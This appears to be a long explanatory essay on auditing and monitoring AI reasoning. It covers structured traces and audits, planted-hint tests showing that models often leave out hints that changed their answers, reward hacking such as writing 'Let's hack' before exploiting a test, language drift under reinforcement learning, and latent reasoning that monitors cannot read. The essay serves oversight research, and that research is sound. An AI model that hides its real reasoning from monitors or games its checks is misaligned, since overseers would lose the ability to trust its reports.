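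The same release lets authors build some kinds of model out of other models. In the example, more prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to less prey. An author can use this small model once for foxes and rabbits and again for rabbits and grass. An auditor then has to understand the pattern only once, but still has to check that it fits both pairs. These diagrams show only whether one quantity raises or lowers another, so they can't show how likely something is.

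ARIA SgAI Notebook's *Changing the frame* shows how a language model could help within CatColab's approach. The data are a sample of US airline itineraries, with separate tables for whole tickets, single directions of travel and individual flights. The language model first imports the data with very few rules. It then proposes stricter ones, for example that each flight must belong to the same ticket as the direction of travel that contains it. A type checker, which is an ordinary program, tests each proposed rule against every row. Many but not all of the proposed rules passed.

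The checker reliably rejects rules that the data contradict, but it can't tell whether a rule will hold for future data. The airline data come out quarterly, so the rule "the quarter is always 1" would pass for every row in a file for January to March, then reject the next file. A person has to notice that the rule describes the sample and not air travel. The example is a demonstration without error rates. In January 2026, Topos wrote that CatColab was only ready for serious conversations with experts from other disciplines about what they need.

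### When the model leaves something out

The main objection to guaranteed safety is that a guarantee is only as good as the world model it relies on, and a model detailed enough to be useful may be too large for anyone to review. Ammann accepts the first point, writing in SoTA Letters that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

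Checking every number in a model isn't enough either. Suppose the alarm's log confirms that it sounds on 5% of nights without a burglary, but nearly all of these false alarms happen in storms:

| Night | Share of nights | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a burglary after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Stormy | 10% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Original program | all | 0.05 | 0.15 |

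The original program is right on average but badly wrong both on nights with storms and on nights without them. An auditor who compares the 0.05 with the log will find nothing to correct, because the error is a missing line about the weather. She might think of storms herself when reading a five-line program, but in a model of a national power grid she would have to notice what is missing among many thousands of assumptions.

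Ammann replies that formal verification at least shows people where to look. They don't have to read the proofs, so they can spend their time on specifications and assumptions. The programme is also funding tools that search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This reply seems right but incomplete. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, and AI should greatly reduce the work such proofs require. On a benchmark Ammann cites, with more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. The models received the specification in every case, so these figures don't measure how well a model or a person can write one.

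Building large models from smaller ones that people have already reviewed should also reduce the work. But the ARIA notebook points out that failures often come from the interaction between the physical and digital sides of a system, not from either side alone. Reviewing the parts separately could miss those failures.

The languages are also meant to handle cases where nobody can justify a single probability. If the author and the auditor can agree only that the chance of a false alarm is between 0.01 and 0.05, the program can give the chance of a burglary as between 0.15 and 0.48. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either end of it alone, though a wide range may be of little use to someone deciding whether to call the police. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify a model's consistency instead of its correctness.

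Finally, a monitor can compare the model with what happens after deployment. The original program predicts about 21 alarms a year and the auditor's version predicts seven, so a year of records would probably show which is closer. But a monitor that only counts alarms would miss the storms, because the yearly total is still 21. Someone would have to think of recording the weather too.

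## Reasoning traces with a fixed structure

When a computer runs a probabilistic program, the written assumptions determine the answer. A language model can also write text that looks like a program but that no computer runs. Each step names an operation, its inputs and its output, and the model writes the output itself, as it would any other text. The trace is therefore less trustworthy than a real program, but it is much easier to search than a page of English because steps of the same kind always have the same name.

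Suppose the library has three lending rules. A member must have no overdue book, owe less than $5 in fines and have fewer than ten books on loan. Ana asks for a book, and the model at the desk writes this trace:

```
Calling list_rules(policy)...
...returned ["no overdue book", "owes less than $5", "fewer than 10 loans"]
Calling get_data("no overdue book", ana)...
...returned "nothing on loan"
Calling check_rule("no overdue book", "nothing on loan")...
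...returned True
Calling get_data("fewer than 10 loans", ana)...
...returned "0 loans"
Calling check_rule("fewer than 10 loans", "0 loans")...
...returned True
Calling decide([True, True])...
...returned "may borrow"
```

Each step looks reasonable, so a hurried reader might accept the decision. But the model listed three rules and checked only two, and it never looked at Ana's fines. A short program can find the omission:

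```
listed  = length of the list that list_rules returned    (here 3)
checked = number of check_rule steps                     (here 2)
flag the trace if listed ≠ checked                       (flagged)
```

Counting the checks would be harder in ordinary English, because a model can describe checking a rule in many different ways. A trace in which the model checks the first rule twice and skips the second would still pass the count, so a stricter audit would also compare the names of the rules.

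Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write such traces and tested audits like this one. The format comes from *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024), which prompted models to write it by giving them a few examples. The model first writes a partial program that lists each operation's name, input and output types, and a short description, with "..." in place of the working code. It then writes the trace as if the program had run. Since there is no code, a step can do anything that people can describe, such as finding a blood pressure in a doctor's notes. For the same reason, the language has no formal semantics, so nothing defines what check_rule has to return for a given input.

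### Training a model on the format

Leng and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on traces that two larger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, had written for puzzles, maths problems and medical calculations. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model the same way, but with ordinary chains of thought.

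In the main test, a model reads notes about a patient and calculates a medical score. Some scores come from a formula and others from a list of rules, each of which can add points. The prompt contains the formula or the rules, so the model has to follow a procedure rather than remember one.

| Test | Ordinary chain of thought | Structured trace |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations with rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
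| Medical calculations with formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical research) | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.1% | 59.9% |

On average the structure made almost no difference to accuracy. It helped most with the medical calculations, which follow an explicit procedure, and lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on GPQA. The drop may be because science questions are harder to break into named steps, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The gain on the rule-based test is about 18 more correct answers out of about 380, and the loss on GPQA Diamond is eight fewer out of 198.

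It is less clear whether a strong reasoning model could adopt the format with so little downside. One model of the same size, trained specifically for reasoning, scored 94% on MATH500, far above both copies. Leng and colleagues tested their training on only one family of models at one size.

The rewards also don't depend on whether the steps are right. In the paper's opening example, a model uses the wrong measurement for one medical rule, skips another and doesn't check the units for a third, yet it gets the right score. Reinforcement learning would reward that trace as much as a perfect one. Developers could add a reward for passing the audits, but then a model might learn to write the right number of check_rule steps without doing the checks.

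### What the audits found

After studying the training examples, Leng and colleagues wrote audits by hand. Each audit is a query on a table that lists a trace's steps with their inputs and outputs. They then compared the accuracy of answers whose traces failed an audit with that of answers whose traces passed.

| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy after failing | Accuracy after passing |
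|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Points from all rules added correctly | 20% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic correct | 49% | 84% | 83% |

The first row is the audit that would flag Ana's trace. About 53 of roughly 380 traces failed it, and about 42 of those, nearly four in five, had wrong answers, so a failure is a useful warning. Passing is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because about 174 of the roughly 327 traces that passed also had wrong answers. The audit therefore caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

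Almost half the formula traces failed the arithmetic audit, with no effect on accuracy. The audit requires an expression to equal its simplified form exactly, while the test accepts any answer close enough to the correct one. For example, if a model divides 70 by 1.75² and writes 22.86, it fails the audit because the exact result begins 22.857, though the difference wouldn't matter to a doctor. An auditor who investigated every failure would waste time on almost half the traces. People should therefore check whether failing an audit predicts anything they care about before they rely on it.

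### Unusual traces

Someone who knows the task has to write such audits. Leng and colleagues also tried what they call a typicality audit, which a program can learn from a collection of traces. It uses only the order of the step names, not the inputs and outputs. A statistical model estimates how probable each sequence is, for example from how often check_rule follows get_data. The audit flags the least probable sequences, and nobody needs to know which answers are correct.

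When one of these statistical models ranked the formula-task traces by typicality, answers were correct for 72% of the least typical third and 97% of the most typical third. On the rule task, the figures for the simplest model were 32% and 57%. The researchers also used typicality to decide which questions to retry. With up to five attempts per question, this took about 55% as many attempts as retrying everything and was slightly more accurate (46.8% against 45.3%). But a single attempt scored 44.2%, and the researchers don't consider the improvement over that significant.

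A typical trace can still be wrong. If a model nearly always forgets the fines, the rare trace that includes them will look unusual, and the audit will flag it instead of the traces that leave them out. Something like this may have happened when Leng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule task. Its most typical traces were 32% accurate and its least typical were 46% accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

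### Well-formed traces with wrong steps

An audit that counts steps can't tell whether a step did what its name promises. Suppose Ana owes $8 and the model does check the rule about fines:

```
Calling get_data("owes less than $5", ana)...
...returned "owes $0"
Calling check_rule("owes less than $5", "owes $0")...
...returned True
```

With this addition, the trace has three rules and three checks, and the check follows from the data. The error is in the first step, and an auditor can find it only by looking up what Ana owes.

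A less accurate model can even produce tidier traces. Leng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of their starting model trained to follow instructions, two examples of the format and applied the audits to its work on the rule task. Each audit failed on at most 5% of its traces, compared with up to 17% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Yet the smaller model got only 31% of the answers right, compared with 39% for Claude. It produced the right steps in the right order but carried them out badly.

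A program can check the steps themselves if it has the correct steps to compare them with. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, chose eight tasks with a standard procedure, such as finding the prime factors of a number. They told models to write every step in a fixed notation, then had a program generate a correct trace and compare the model's trace with it. This can reveal a skipped part of the search, a wrong calculation, or an "unfaithful conclusion", their term for a final answer that contradicts the trace.

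However, a program that can generate the correct trace can solve the problem without the model, and people mostly want a model for work where no such program exists, such as reading a doctor's notes. A contradiction between the trace and the answer is also only the most visible kind of unfaithfulness. Even when the two agree, the model may have reached the answer in some other way, as experiments on free-text reasoning have shown.

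### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Chain* by editing what models had written. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each item of a rubric as true or false, then adding up the points for the true items. The researchers changed items, which left exactly one correct new grade each time, and asked the model for the grade again. They did the same with checklists for fact-checking, queries on tables and step-by-step records of what a piece of code does, using 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

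The models often did not follow the edited checklists. In fact-checking, their verdicts matched their original checklists in about 72% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited checklists in only about 49%. The drop was about as large in two of the other three tasks.

The drop was largest where a model could easily answer without the trace. The biggest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own record of the code in 74% of cases, but only 16% of cases also matched after the record was edited. It probably worked out the output from the code and ignored the altered record. That is sensible if the only aim is a correct answer, but it means the answer didn't depend on the record. In chemistry grading, where the model needs the rubric to work out the grade, another large model fell only from 70% to 64%.

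The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. A doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist may therefore find that the diagnosis doesn't change. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had already gone wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

Stronger instructions to follow the checklist helped only a little, but training models to follow edited checklists helped a lot. The problem largely disappeared when the model had to pass its checklist to an external tool that computed the answer. Part of this improvement came from avoiding the model's errors in adding up points, but the tool also prevented the model from bypassing the checklist.

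The library could do this too, using ordinary software that takes the three results from the trace and lends the book only if all are True. The model might still reach a decision first and fill in the checklist to match. To make this harder, the library could run each step separately, giving the model only one rule and its data each time. *Watch Your Steps* proposes running single steps in isolation for much the same reason.

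| Design | What the answer has to depend on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the trace and then the answer | Nothing in the trace, because the model can still use the question directly | The answer ignores the trace |
| The model writes a checklist and a program computes the answer | The checklist | The model fills in the checklist to suit an answer |
| Each step runs separately with its own inputs, and a program combines the results | The outputs of the separate steps | A step misreads its inputs |

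Leng and colleagues' traces belong in the first row. Their audits can show that a model departed from the procedure, but not that it used the procedure to reach its answer.

### NormCode and what each step can see

NormCode, the planning language with separate versions for author, machine and reviewer, builds isolation into the plan. An author lists the inputs of every step, and the step receives nothing else. The check for overdue books could look like this in the authors' version:

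```
<- overdue books
    <= select the loans that are past their due date
    <- current loans
```

We read it from the bottom up. The current loans are the input, the middle line is the instruction for what to do with them, and the overdue books are the output. Because the step receives only current loans, the model can't count Ana's late return last spring against her. An auditor can confirm this from the plan alone, without trusting the model's explanation of its reasons.

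NormCode also separates steps that call a language model from steps that only move data, such as collecting items in a list or repeating a step for each item. Ordinary software handles the second kind and always gives the same result for the same input. Every step has a number that shows its place in the plan, and the system stores each step's input and output. If the library wrongly refuses Carla a book, an auditor can go back through the numbered steps to the first wrong output. The auditor can also pause a run before a step, change that step's input and see what happens.

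Isolation has drawbacks. A workflow that takes 10 lines in an ordinary programming language may take 30 in NormCode. If an early step summarises a document and leaves out an exception, later steps that receive only the summary can't recover it. Isolation also doesn't control how the model uses its input, so a model that receives Ana's current loans can still misread a date.

The evidence for NormCode is thin. *NormCode* reports two demonstrations. In one, the system added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake, but the plan ran Python code to do the arithmetic, so the result is little evidence about steps in which a language model has to use judgement. In the other, NormCode's own compiler ran as a NormCode plan of about 50 steps, which shows that the language can express a complicated workflow. Nobody has yet compared NormCode with other systems on standard tests or measured whether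 auditors find more errors when they use it. *NormCode* also warns that compiling a plan "validates structure, not intent".

### TRACE and lasting changes

A wrong answer at the desk may matter less than a wrong entry in Ben's file, because other programs will rely on that entry later. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, therefore propose that an AI system should not save a memory, approve a plan or change an obligation until there is a record of the reasoning behind it. The name stands for Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence. Suppose the library's system is about to suspend Ben's card because of the book he has at home. A few of the record's fields might look like this:

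```
claim_text:    "Ben has an overdue book"
claim_type:    factual
evidence:      loan2, not yet returned
missing:       due date of loan2
final_status:  defer
```

A claim's type determines how the system should test it. A claim that fines cause people to return books sooner would need more evidence than a claim that fines and earlier returns are correlated, so the record has extra fields for causal claims. Other fields hold objections, the tests the claim failed, and the version of the policy used to reach the verdict.

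Before storing a record, a program checks that it has the required form. Nobody can change a stored record, only add a revision, so an auditor can later see what the system had accepted as true when it acted. If a record is missing, incomplete or unreadable, the software that wants to act must treat that as a reason not to act. Even when the verdict is favourable, the software doesn't have to act. If the claim "Carla has an overdue book" is accepted, the library's software might send her a reminder automatically but ask a librarian before it cancels her membership. The software then adds what it did to the record.

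In Ben's case, this rule would prevent a mistake if whoever writes the record notices the missing date, but TRACE can't guarantee that. Any program may write a record, including a language model in a single call, and a model that has already chosen to suspend Ben could invent a due date and still produce a valid record. The rule requires a record for any lasting change, but the record doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

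Chang and Chang recognise part of this problem. They argue that language models lack the machinery for reasoning, yet their own procedure for writing records uses such models in some of its stages. They answer that each output goes into a defined field, where other programs and people can test it, and that somebody must measure how reliable the stages are, which nobody has done so far. In the paper's main example, a flood rescue, a plan looks promising but rests on weak evidence, so the system waits for a drone to check and then approves a different route. They present this as an illustration and leave a planned benchmark and a full test to future work.

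### Two proposals with little evidence

The Knowing Markup Language is for exchanging knowledge more than for recording reasoning. An application and a language model use it to send each other trees of labelled items. According to Knowing, the app the language was designed for, each item has an identifier, and marks such as [created], [updated] and [deleted] show what changed. If a user asks what lions eat, the model adds an item under "Lion" with the mark [created], so the user can see what the model contributed. Anyone may use and adapt the language if they credit its source. Ehnemark (2025) argues in the five-page paper *Bridging Human Cognition and AI* that the language makes AI more transparent, but the abstract reports no experiment. The marks can show that a model added a claim, but not where the claim came from or whether it is true.

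*SynLang and Symbiotic Epistemology* (Kapusta, 2025) presents SynLang as a protocol for people and AI to reason together. Its format does call for reasons. Each message states the task, recipient, context and question, then names the kinds of reasoning involved, such as "comparative analysis", and explains each in a line with a confidence between 0 and 1. These lines are also called TRACE, but are unrelated to Chang and Chang's records. The writer of a message chooses the confidence figures, and no program computes them from evidence. Kapusta reports that the models' figures seem reasonably well calibrated, but gives no measurements.

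Kapusta's main evidence is one conversation, selected from several, about how the philosophy of AI relates to classical philosophy. The model's first answer was thin, so the user asked for a fuller one that included Heidegger and Aristotle. The second answer followed the format and gave a confidence of 0.96. Kapusta describes it as comprehensive, but it mentions neither philosopher. A program that searched the answer for the two names would have detected the omission.

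## Chains of thought in ordinary language

Most language models write ordinary prose before they answer, often thousands of words of it, rather than reasoning in named steps that a program could count. This prose has no formal semantics, but a reader can still learn a lot from it, because on hard problems a model often can't reach the answer without writing something down.

### Why a model has to write things down

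Suppose five books stand on a shelf and somebody keeps swapping two of them. A model that has to give the final order could write this:

```
start:           A B C D E
swap 1 and 3:    C B A D E
swap 3 and 4:    C B D A E
swap 1 and 4:    A B D C E
```

The model can work out each line from just the previous line and one swap. Without these lines, it has to work out all the swaps within a fixed number of layers before it writes its answer. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

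*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes this argument. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. Such circuits can't even tell whether an arbitrarily long list of bits contains an even number of ones. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can.

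Experiments agree with the theory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small transformers on problems from the same mathematical family as the bookshelf. With a chain, the models gave the right answer at every input length, and when the researchers erased the chain, the models did no better than chance. But the paper points out that the chain doesn't have to be faithful or readable for this to work. The model needs the tokens to carry information, and in principle it could use them as a private code. In practice, models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do.

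The argument also doesn't apply to easy problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps help with tasks that must be done in sequence, but not with tasks that a model can do in parallel. A decision about Ana's loan, with three rules and a few records, is probably easy enough for a large model to make before it writes anything. Its chain of thought may still describe the decision correctly, but the decision doesn't depend on that.

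### Planted hints

To find out how often a chain of thought leaves out something important, researchers plant a hint and measure its influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
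4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The design comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These figures made many people doubt that chains of thought were useful for oversight.

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The size of a model hardly predicted its score, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

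| Hint | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

We can't conclude that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for what counted as an acknowledgement was probably looser.

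Measured faithfulness depends heavily on that standard. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, the same search followed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. For the professor hints, the panel method gave 97.3% and the strict judge 53.9%. A chain can mention the professor and then present an unrelated argument for C. The panel method usually counted that as faithful, while the strict judge required the chain to show that the answer depended on the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one of these methods and seventh by the other. Anyone who reports a single faithfulness figure should therefore also publish the instructions they gave the judge.

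An auditor also needs the chain. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests they suppress it. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so they did that without giving reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

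### What a monitor can predict

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a model writes "Let's hack" before it exploits a flaw in a test, a reader learns that it intends to cheat, even if the chain omits most of the model's computation. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The reader is usually another language model, which researchers call a monitor.

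In the tests that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses, the monitor sees the chain and some information about the task, but not the final answer. There are three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers run a question with and without an outside influence, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect the influence.
- In a process test, it has to identify how the model worked, for example which theorems it applied.
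- In an outcome test, it has to predict something about the result, for example whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked necessary information.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that takes less work and doesn't require planted hints. A language model rates each chain for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. However, a clear and complete argument would score well even if the model that wrote it had reached its answer in another way.

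A monitor can also score well without being good enough to rely on. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It raises about 109 flags, and about 100 of them are false. This may be acceptable if the developer can discard a flagged run and try again, but it is a serious problem if a person has to investigate each one.

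### The 2025 position paper

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity. About 40 researchers signed the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without thinking out loud, and models tend to think out loud even when they don't have to. The second reason is weaker, because training can change a habit more easily than it can remove a limit on computation.

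The case for monitoring therefore depends on whether dangerous behaviour requires hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it usually does when a plan has many steps and must avoid detection, but they leave the question open. A model that people trust with important tasks might do serious damage in one simple step. Even on a hard task, the written reasoning could look harmless while the relevant reasoning stays in the model's activations.

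"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes four ways developers could lose the chance to monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. More reinforcement learning on final answers could make the chain drift from readable English. Developers could train the chain directly, for example to be shorter or less offensive, and make it a worse record of how the model decides. Training the final answer to be polished could have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the chain and the answer. New architectures could also let models reason without text.

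They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which model to train or release. But if training the reasoning directly made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might be right to do it. They also decline to recommend that companies show users the full chain. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies might then train the chain to avoid embarrassment.

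### Language drift

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) examine the first of these dangers. In one example, a dog groomer charges $100 and gives new customers a 30% discount. A small model correctly answers that the grooming costs $70, but its reasoning includes the sentence "The cost of the dog is $100." The sentence is normal English, but in this chain "the dog" has come to mean the grooming.

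The model had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer and ignores the steps. The alternative in the study is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, including their steps. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as a distance between two probability distributions, one for what people would write and one for what the model writes:

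```
drift = Σ P(steps, answer) × ln( P(steps, answer) / M(steps, answer) )
```

P is the probability that people would write these steps and this answer, M is the probability that the model would, and the result is averaged over all prompts. The drift is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that people might write.

They prove three theorems:

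1. RLVR puts no upper limit on drift.
2. Supervised fine-tuning does put a limit on it.
3. Any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward that a model can reach.

The first proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the steps people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. This model gets the full reward, so the reward doesn't rule it out. The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length, that people have some small probability of writing any possible text, and that only the final answer affects the reward. They also treat any sequence of models as a training run as long as the average reward never falls. Real training moves in small steps from an existing model, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started. The first theorem therefore shows only that drift is possible.

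The third theorem sounds more alarming, because it seems to imply that readable reasoning must cost accuracy. But its definition of drift includes the answer as well as the steps. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, whatever steps they write, and a model writes exactly the same steps as people do:

| Model's chance of the right answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
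| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

The drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty, even though every step remains ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that if most people get a problem wrong, a model that copies those people's steps and then gives the right answer must mean something different by the steps.

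That is plausible, but the model could also write steps that everyone can follow even though hardly anyone would have thought of them, as a mathematician does in a clear new proof. Such a text is improbable but readable, so the theorem doesn't establish that readability reduces accuracy. Nobody has yet tested this experimentally.

### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller tested whether RLVR leads to more drift than imitation. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They ran both kinds of training five times on each model, with a different random seed each time. They then cut the chains off at different points and asked three other models to guess the answer from what remained, without seeing the question. A chain counts as legible if these other models guess well.

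| Model | Accuracy before training | After imitation | After RLVR | Legibility of RLVR chains compared with imitation | Legibility to the model's own sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

A negative number means that readers found the RLVR chains harder to follow. This was the result for Llama and Gemma, which could barely solve the problems before RLVR, but not for Qwen. Qwen could already solve most of them, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of generating another question. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover something new. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three models, and Qwen may differ from the others in ways unrelated to how new the task was.

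In the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at reading each other's chains of thought than the imitation runs were, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. Each run's chains of thought had apparently changed in a different way. A developer therefore can't assume that another run of the same model will be a good monitor, and the same problem could affect agents that write messages to each other.

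Some of the difference may come from the order of the text rather than its meaning. In several published examples, the RLVR model restates the facts before calculating, while the imitation model starts calculating immediately. If we cut both chains in the middle, the RLVR chain contains fewer results, even if a person could read it easily.

It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models. Sullivan and Koller used one easy dataset, and the drift they saw is mild compared with some fragments from large models. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, the model wrote "Ear illusions" in the middle of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study in which frontier models sometimes wrote illegible passages and performed considerably worse when researchers removed them, so the strange text can be useful. Frontier developers also combine many kinds of training, and the theorems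 don't predict how much drift a particular combination will produce.

### The price of readable reasoning

There is little evidence on how much performance models lose when their reasoning is kept readable. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning and mixed English with Chinese in its chains of thought. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, which made the text more readable but lowered performance. Mixing languages isn't necessarily a drift away from ordinary language, however, since bilingual people do it too.

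In the small training runs, however, Llama and Gemma were both more legible and more accurate after imitation than after RLVR. Qwen was much more accurate after RLVR, and its chains were about as legible. None of the three models had to give up accuracy for readability, which is encouraging for tasks where people can supply good worked solutions. But problems that nobody has solved have no solutions to imitate, and developers most need reinforcement learning for these problems.

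Rewarding readable text also has the same risk as rewarding traces that pass an audit, because a model can learn to produce the text without using it to reach its answer. A fair test of the tradeoff would have to train the same large model with and without a readability reward, then compare accuracy, legibility and performance on planted hints.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some models can reason without writing text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds the activation from its last layer back in as its next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this several times before writing an answer. This takes far fewer steps than a written chain, but leaves no reasoning for people to read.

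Recurrent depth is a different technique, in which a model sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. Researchers also call such a model a looped transformer. If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, each token goes through the equivalent of 120 layers. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use them.

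*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes comparing such designs by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that a network can do without a readable intermediate step. In an ordinary transformer, this depth is proportional to the number of layers.

A model's opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a whole stretch of text over many rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read the text between rounds. If they can't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which was 48 in the calculation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a stricter definition,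 but it still counts text as natural language after reinforcement learning. The measure can therefore help identify a problem with a new architecture, but it can't detect whether words have changed their meaning.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well a monitor could assess versions of a small Llama model that reasoned in text and versions that reasoned in latent states. They trained all the versions further to rely on hints, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020". The hints were always correct. For each question, the monitor had to predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It could not see what the model would have answered without the hint.

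The scores below are approximate. They show how often a monitor ranks a random case in which the hint changed the answer above a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The latent model in the table is CODI, one of the two tested.

| What the monitor reads | Maths | Maths, new dataset | Everyday questions | Everyday questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
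| Written chain and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Latent model: answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Latent model: latent states converted to words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Latent model: activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In maths, the written chain often showed when a hint had changed the answer: the answer then contradicted the last step of the calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% otherwise. A monitor with access to the latent model's activations did almost as well. For everyday questions, the written chain was much less useful, because a model can give plausible reasons for almost any answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

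This helps developers more than outside auditors, who rarely get access to activations. The activation monitor was also a small classifier trained on labelled examples of this one behaviour, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The classifier was less reliable on new everyday questions, where its score for the other latent model fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The study covers a single model with a billion parameters and no recurrent depth, so we can't tell from it how well the same monitors would work on a large looped model.

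### GPT-6 Astra

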